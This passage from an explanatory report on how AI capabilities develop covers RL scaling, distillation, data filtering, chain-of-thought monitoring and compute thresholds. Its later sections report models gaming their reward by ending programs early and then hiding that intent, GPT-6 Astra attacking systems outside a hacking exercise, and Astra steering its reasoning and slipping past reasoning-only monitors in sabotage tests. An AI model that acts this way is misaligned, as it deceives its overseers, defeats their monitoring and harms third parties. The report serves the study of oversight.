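| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| A harness in which copies of a model plan and check their work | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
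| A trained verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

The last row shows why these figures don't measure general progress. Instruction tuning made the model far more useful to people giving it instructions, but it didn't help for many other purposes. The gains also don't simply multiply when developers combine methods, since two methods may fix the same weakness.

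The models in these studies are now old. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same measure in 2025 to early models that reason at length before they answer. It estimated that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining computation to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on three tests of science and mathematics. Part of that gain comes from the extra computation o1 uses to reason about each question.

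### How RL improves with computation

Hoffmann's scaling law let developers forecast the loss of a large pretraining run from smaller ones, but RL had no such rule. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. (A GPU-hour is an hour's work by one of the processors used for training.) They trained an 8-billion-parameter model mainly on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back. Its pass rate $R$ after an amount of computation $C$ followed the curve

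$$R = R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply it climbs. For example, suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway after 2,000 GPU-hours:

| GPU-hours | Pass rate if $B=1$ | Pass rate if $B=2$ |
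|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33% | 28% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 4,000 | 47% | 52% |
| 16,000 | 56% | 59% |
| 100,000 | 59% | 60% |

In either case, the last 84,000 hours add very little.

In Khatri and colleagues' longest run, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000. They also found that training methods have different ceilings. Calculating the network's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, while changing the order of the problems or the scaling of the advantages mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. A method that leads early in training can therefore end up with a lower pass rate than another.

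The curve is less certain to hold far beyond the measured range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau appears only after more training than most researchers can afford. Before that, a simpler rule fits about equally well: each doubling of computation adds the same number of points. Both rules gave reliable forecasts in mathematics for up to twice the computation used to fit them, but did worse on coding and planning. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues likewise tested the curve only up to twice the computation used to fit it.

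The ceiling also depends on the model and the set of problems. Khatri and colleagues increased computation by repeating the same roughly 52,000 problems. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that with a much larger model, they matched and then passed the small model's results using a sixth of the RL computation. Developers who reach a plateau can therefore start from a better base model or find new problems.

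New problems can be expensive, though. Dwarkesh describes copying websites and office software for models to practise on as slow, labour-intensive work.

RL computation has grown quickly partly because it started small. R1-Zero's RL took about 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining computation. OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL computation for o3 as for o1. For a model like R1-Zero, two tenfold increases would make RL use almost four times as much computation as pretraining, so this rate of growth can't continue for long without much larger budgets.

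### How far behind are open models?

Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones shows how quickly new capabilities spread. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that, since January, the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025 it had estimated the lag at three months.

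The figures of four months and 8 points measure different things, so they are consistent even though OpenAI took more than eight months to gain about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, almost 8 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, which followed three days later. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed 151.6 only five months before Kimi K2.6 came out, and closed models had improved quickly in between.

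The lag is longer on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some of the difference could come from outside companies running the open models badly. Even so, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that recent open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made closed models commercially successful.

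Distillation explains some of this, but it is hard to say how much. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Training on a stronger model's outputs can make up for some of that difference, and it takes little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models.

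The amount of computation that distillation saves varies widely between tests. Distillation from R1 appeared to reduce the pretraining computation needed by a factor of several on a set of hard science questions, and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. Epoch AI guesses that the saving across a broad range of skills is a factor of several, which would narrow a tenfold gap in computation but not close it.

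As a rough check, a tenfold difference in training computation should be worth about 15 points on the ECI, but the observed gap is 8. Distillation could explain the smaller gap, but so could ideas that open developers copied from published research or invented themselves. The tenfold figure also covers all spending on computing, only part of which goes into training the final model.

Distillation also works less well for small students. On AIME, R1's student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, compared with 55.5% for the one with 7 billion and 28.9% for the one with 1.5 billion. A closed developer can slow imitators by restricting access to its best model. A student that has to work on its own over many steps probably still needs RL, so its developers also need verifiable environments.

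### Learning after deployment

People get better at a new job by doing it, but developers freeze a language model's weights before they release it. Some researchers consider this inability to learn from use the most important gap in current AI. Dwarkesh argues that the most valuable information, such as how an organisation really works and which mistakes the model makes there, becomes available only once the model is in use. By his estimate, 30 to 50% of a laboratory's computation goes to serving users, and almost none of that work improves the model.

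Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, attribute the problem to the separation of two kinds of learning. System A learns from observation, as in pretraining, and System B learns from action, as in RL. In animals each constantly informs the other, whereas in AI, engineers decide when each happens and on what data. They propose a System M that would make these decisions from internal signals such as uncertainty and prediction error. System M is only a design, and The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* explains that finding a good one would require simulating huge numbers of agents through whole lifetimes of learning.

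The opposing view is that a model can learn what it needs within its context. Dwarkesh doubts this but gives the argument for it: RL on thousands of varied environments may teach a model to pick up new skills during a session, and a long enough context could hold the first six months of a job. Results from Lampinen and colleagues give this view some support, because their model often used facts more flexibly when they were in its context than when they were stored in its weights.

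Today's contexts are short for this purpose. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* puts the longest at about 2 million tokens, or roughly 25 novels. Spread over 125 working days, that is 16,000 tokens a day, about a fifth of a novel. Models also often get worse as the context fills. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has suggested that this can happen when developers train with shorter contexts than they later offer. Dwarkesh takes the decline as a sign that practice on short tasks may not carry over to long ones.

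Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI disagrees with the "missing piece" view. He expects larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a new method. Another critic, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, thinks models could transform the world even if they never learned on the job, which doesn't contradict Dwarkesh's claim about what they lack.

In early 2026, according to Transformer, AI products relied on substitutes for learning during use. Chatbots saved notes about a user in a separate database for later use, and companies could fine-tune a small set of extra weights for their own needs. These methods are useful for facts and small adjustments, but don't amount to learning a whole new trade. Google had published experimental designs in which a small memory module updates its own weights during use while the main model stays fixed. Obstacles to updating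 a whole model this way include catastrophic forgetting and the risk that hostile users could deliberately teach it bad behaviour.

### When AI systems supply the scarce input

AI systems can already write code, draft skill files, teach other models and help build practice environments. If they do these tasks well, each generation could make the next one arrive sooner.

The developers' own figures suggest a growing contribution. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of them, which measure quite different things:

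- **Code.** Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per person per day to its codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More lines don't necessarily mean more progress.
- **Productivity.** Anthropic researchers estimated that its model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. This is their own impression, and a wider survey of technical workers by the testing organisation METR found gains of 1.4 to 2 times.
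- **Research decisions.** In Anthropic's comparison with its human researchers, Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.
- **Use.** OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A rise from 0.1% to 10% would fit that description.

Independent tests of one job, the later training of models, were less encouraging. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), AI agents tried to turn base models into useful assistants without help. The developers' own assistants averaged 51.1%, and no agent came close. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17%. Agents did get some good results on narrow tasks. For example, GPT-5.2 raised a model's score on school mathematics from 20.4% to nearly 56%. But almost all the agents' models did worse than guessing on hard science questions. Developers have released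 much stronger models since then.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when such help would become self-sustaining, so that progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. In simplified form, their condition is

$$r\times e\times s>1.$$

Here $r$ is how fast efficiency grows relative to research effort. It is set to 1 because both seem to have roughly tripled each year. $s$ is the 6.5 ECI points that a model gains when efficiency grows by a factor of Euler's number, about 2.7. The variable $e$ is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra ECI point, so it must exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15%, to meet the condition.

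To estimate it, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic's researchers went from no benefit to a fourfold one over that period, each point added

$$4^{1/16}-1=9\%.$$

This is below the 15% threshold, so the feedback would fade without more people and computing power. By the same calculation, researchers would have needed a roughly tenfold benefit to reach it.

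The margin disappears under one of the estimates in the table above, which has efficiency growing tenfold a year. Using that rate for $r$ and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. On the other hand, the fourfold benefit is probably too high, and research effort may now be growing faster than threefold because of AI coding, which would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues describe their calculation as very rough and expect the benefit per point to keep rising.

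Even if the feedback passed the threshold, it could stall when something else became scarce. Suppose training has two steps that each use 50 units of computation, and AI cuts one of them to 5 units. The total falls from 100 to 55, so efficiency less than doubles. Experiments could become such a bottleneck, since one estimate is that they used 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024, while final training runs used only 10%.

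Better algorithms may also need more computation before they help. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is

$$\min(A,T)\times T,$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ the training computation. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising $A$ to 1,000 changes nothing until $T$ also rises.

They think an acceleration is more likely to begin in areas such as software and mathematics, where a program can easily check the results and AI systems can supply their own practice problems. Capabilities could keep growing at a much more ordinary pace in areas that depend on slow or ambiguous feedback from the world.

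## What can overseers see and control under each route?

An overseer is anyone responsible for what an AI system does, such as its developer, a company that uses it or a regulator. If an overseer is worried about a particular skill, such as breaking into computers, four questions matter. Can people read the skill? Can they predict it before it appears? Can they remove it? Does the system gain it before or after safety testing? The answers differ between the routes:

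| Route | Can people read it? | Can they predict it? | Can they remove it? | When does it arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coding | Yes, in the code | Mostly | Yes, by deleting the code | At any time, including after release |
| Training on data | Only in part | Overall progress, but often not single skills | Mainly by filtering the data beforehand | Usually before testing |
| Instruction | Yes, in the text | Partly, since a model may not follow the text | Yes, by deleting the text | Often after release |
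| Imitation | The demonstrations, but the weights only in part | Roughly, from what the demonstrator can do | Mainly by choosing the demonstrations | Before testing, or later if someone fine-tunes the model |
| Invention | Saved code and notes, but the weights only in part | Least of all | Mainly by changing the tasks or the reward and retraining | Usually in training, sometimes in use |

### Does readable text make a system safe?

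An overseer can read code and skill files, correct a line or delete the whole file. That advantage makes them look like the safest places for a skill, but reading a file doesn't tell the overseer everything the system will do with it.

Models can also write text much faster than people can check it. When Li and colleagues let a model extend its own screenwriting rules without a limit, one rule card grew to 2,500 lines. It had become more like a log of problems in particular stories than general advice, so they capped every card at 1,200 tokens.

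With a large library, the overseer also has to know which files the model will load. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 80,000 skills, in which selection became 31 to 44% less accurate when the selecting system could see only short descriptions instead of the full text. The survey also warns that a model trained together with its library can come to depend on the quirks of one version of a file, so correcting that file may break tasks that used to work.

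A model may not follow an instruction even when it has read it, though a clear instruction can help a great deal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the rules excluded the internet more explicitly. The model often noted that the exercise might be a simulation, so it could behave differently on real networks.

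Badhe and colleagues conclude that people can fully check an ordinary software tool before use but can only partly check a skill file. An audit they cite found harmful files among 98,440 in public registries, so organisations should vet other people's skill files as carefully as they vet software.

### What can interpretability establish about weights?

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal activity. They have explained some small networks almost completely, such as one trained to do modular addition. In large models, they can trace parts of the computation behind an answer, or strengthen and weaken single features. These methods can provide good evidence that a model has a skill or tendency.

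Showing that a skill is absent is much harder. A large model has too many features for people to examine, and a skill may depend on features that nobody has identified. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An explanation that holds for one prompt may not hold for another. As of 2026, no published method can list every skill in a large model's weights. Developers still rely on tests of behaviour, and a model that fails such a test may have the skill but need a better prompt or harness to show it.

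It is also hard to predict what a model will learn from training, since a forecast of the average loss doesn't show which skills will appear. With imitation, the demonstrator's abilities are a rough guide to what the system will learn. Invention is the least predictable route, because developers specify the result they want and leave the method open.

### Filtering the training data

Once a skill is in the weights, it is difficult to remove. Developers often train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this usually leaves the underlying knowledge in place, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering the pretraining data could keep biology related to bioweapons out of a model from the start. The test questions covered related but harmless facts, so the scores are a stand-in for dangerous knowledge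 and don't measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

The filter worked as follows:

1. A program searched each document for terms from a list. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in.
2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the flagged documents and decided which to remove.
3. The strictest version skipped the second step and removed every flagged document.

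The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. On one of the two main tests, the models trained on filtered data did no better than guessing. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't drop, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The effect also lasted through further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps. The models learned some of it but still knew much less than the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal activity when an unwanted subject comes up. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking but didn't restore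 the filtered models' missing knowledge.

The researchers then wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and included the relevant summary in each prompt. The filtered models now did well, as the unfiltered model did. Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights, but the models could still use facts supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking made this harder, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with text in the prompt.

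Blocking one route to a capability therefore doesn't necessarily block the others. Filtering pretraining data stops a model from learning a fact during pretraining, but a user can still put the fact in the prompt, or a harness can fetch it with a search tool. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model on demonstrations. If a program can check success, the model may also be able to find a method by trial and error. These other routes all depend on general skills, such as reading and reasoning, that developers want to keep. Filters also can't catch traits that pass between models through seemingly unrelated text, as in subliminal learning.

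O'Brien (2026) has since written that the paper may have been too optimistic. In 2025, the researchers argued that giving a model dangerous text added little risk, because a person with the same text could read it. By autumn 2026, O'Brien was getting a great deal of help from AI agents on programming tasks O'Brien already knew how to do, and no longer found that argument convincing. O'Brien now considers filtering insufficient by itself for open models, because users can fine-tune them or give them any text.

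Filtering probably works better for specific facts than for skills that overlap with useful ones. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had removed hacking-related data from the pretraining and RL of its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general programming. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company had verified the results, but a modest drop would make sense if much of the skill comes from programming in general.

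### Reward hacking in language models

If the check used in invention has a flaw, a model can earn the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. The hide-and-seek players did this when they rode on boxes, and language models do it when they pass software tests without solving the problem.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model that OpenAI was training on programming tasks. The model was rewarded when its code passed a set of tests, but because of a bug, ending the program early also counted as a pass. The model discovered this and began ending programs early on many tasks instead of writing the code.

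The researchers used a second model, GPT-4o, to look for such cheating. It caught 95% of cases when it could read the reasoning that the first model wrote before acting, and 60% when it could see only the actions. The plan to cheat was often explicit in the reasoning.

They then tried lowering the reward whenever the reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model cheated less at first, but with more training it went on cheating and stopped mentioning it, so the penalty had mainly removed the evidence. Repairing the faulty test is safer, although developers can't foresee every flaw. This kind of cheating appears during training, when developers can still catch it before release. Catching it matters because learning to cheat can also lead to misbehaviour on other tasks, a form of emergent misalignment.

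### What does written reasoning reveal?

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, gives overseers something to read even though the skill itself is in the weights. But it is only useful for oversight if it affects the answer and contains the important steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it had carried the one when adding numbers, but it had actually added them a different way.

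Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured both properties. To see whether the reasoning affects the answer, they cut it off after $k$ tokens and made the model answer immediately. Let $p_k$ be the probability it then gives to its eventual answer, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$ tokens. Their score is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T),$$

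where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 wherever the reasoning stops, the score is 0, because the reasoning made no difference. If the probability is 0.1 during the first half and 0.9 during the second, the score is about 0.18 (using natural logarithms).

To test the other property, sufficiency, Yu and colleagues removed the final answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, which answered once with the question and once without it. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if both answers agreed. This test is lenient, since reasoning can pass it with some steps missing.

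They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL on 40 kinds of task, one at a time, rewarding only the outcome. After training, the reasoning mattered less to the answer on 19 of the tasks and was less sufficient for reaching it on 17. In one matrix task, accuracy rose while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Where the reasoning scored low on these two measures, training the model to answer directly worked about as well, so it could apparently solve many of these tasks without reasoning. Both measures reliably improved on tasks where RL raised accuracy by more than 50 points.

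Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations before RL made the reasoning more informative, and so did adding the two measures to the reward. Yu and colleagues rewarded reasoning that affected the answer, which differs from penalising a model for admitting that it cheated. However, a model could learn to exploit any reward for its reasoning.

### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

On 3 September 2026, the day it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a decline in this kind of oversight. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's monitorability (how well a monitor, usually another AI model, can detect misbehaviour) was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a mid-2025 paper that called chains of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents.

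In ordinary tests, most of the decline came from shorter reasoning that left out the evidence a monitor needs. The gap mostly closed when the reasoning was longer, though not on every test. Astra also described some misbehaviour in milder terms. In one test of coding tasks that couldn't be done honestly, it tended to describe a reward hack as a normal way to organise code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often said outright it was bypassing a restriction. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did somewhat better than they had with the older model, but monitors that saw both actions and reasoning generally did worse.

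Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI tested this by asking models to follow odd rules there, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, these were the success rates:

| Model | Reasoning that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. Its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk, but its answer was still correct. The question was factual, and Astra could probably answer it from memory. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning for a hard problem inside unrelated text, so the risk may be limited to tasks it can do without written reasoning. But Astra can do many more of these tasks than earlier models could.

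OpenAI also instructed Astra to sabotage simulated company systems and hide this from monitors. Astra sometimes got past monitors that read only its reasoning. It almost never got past a sensitive monitor that saw everything, but such a monitor also raises many false alarms. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice sometimes did not give the sabotage the highest priority, the level that alerts the security team.

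These tests show what Astra can do when asked to evade monitoring, not how often it would try. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. OpenAI cites this as evidence that Astra is better aligned. It may well be, but fewer flags are weaker evidence if Astra's misbehaviour is harder for monitors to detect.

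OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra gained so much control over its reasoning. The control increased during RL, although the company is fairly confident that it didn't significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly. It is also quite confident that Astra's architecture isn't the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs its internal activity through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing each token. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were worried mainly about the precedent, because if other companies take the technique further, future models might do most of their reasoning where nobody can read it.

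OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model is safe. It is studying alternatives, including monitors that read a model's internal activity.

### Training computation as a legal trigger

Regulators can't test every model for every skill, so some laws use the amount of computation spent on training to decide which models need attention. They count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as one multiplication. A common estimate for a language model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens is

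$$C\approx 6ND.$$

For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives about $5.9\times10^{23}$ FLOP.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, about 17 times Chinchilla's total. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

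Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model someone else trained generally becomes the legal provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The guidelines treat this threshold as an indicator of significant change.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and RL. These developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

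### A model that improves without crossing a threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens, which takes about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP. In safety tests with a basic harness, the model finds a serious flaw in 15% of test programs. Six months later, another company gets access to the model and writes a harness that saves the model's notes and lets it retry failed attempts. Specialists add 30 skill files, and the success rate rises to 45%.

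The weights haven't changed, so this improvement added no training computation. The one-third rule would apply only if a modification took more than $6.7\times10^{24}$ FLOP. Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens would take $6\times10^{20}$ FLOP, or 0.003% of the original training. To reach the threshold, the company would have to train it on about 11 trillion tokens.

Some duties could still apply. In the EU, the original developer was already above the threshold and must continue to manage the model's risks after release. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for such developers, access to new tools may be a reason to update their risk assessment. The second company has duties that depend on how people use its product. For instance, it must make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI system. Once the Act's stricter rules for high-risk uses apply, they would also cover the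 product if it were used for such a purpose, such as screening job applicants. Ordinary law on hacking, negligence and defective products doesn't depend on how much computation was used in training.

SB 53 wouldn't apply to this model, because $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP is below California's threshold of $10^{26}$. If the original had taken more than that and its own developer had added the harness, the developer would have to decide whether the model now counted as "substantially modified". The law requires large developers to describe in their published plans how they decide this, so two companies could reach different answers about similar changes.

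### The case for and against compute thresholds

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends using the amount of computation spent on training as a first filter for deciding which models deserve closer study. A developer can estimate this amount before training starts, when no one can yet test the model's skills, and regulators can check it against records of hardware and spending. It also tracks general capability fairly well among models trained at about the same time. A high threshold exempts small companies and most university researchers. On this view, a threshold only has to pick out a small group of models that probably includes most of the dangerous ones, even if it doesn't measure danger itself.

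*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) objects that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. If training efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes $10^{25}$ FLOP today, the EU threshold, will take about $1.1\times10^{24}$ in two years. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest reasoning models in January 2025, took only about a third of the threshold. It uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of $3.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP for pretraining. The RL for R1-Zero added less than 4% to that.

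Legislators can partly deal with this by changing the number. The EU lets the Commission amend its threshold, and California requires a yearly review of its definitions. But lowering the number also brings in many harmless models, and no number covers a capability that comes from a harness or a skill file. Someone has to test the whole product to find those capabilities, and test it again when its tools or instructions change substantially. A developer can also document such additions. On 29 September 2026, 26 days after Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix to its system card describing "dots", always-on agents that it had built on the existing model.
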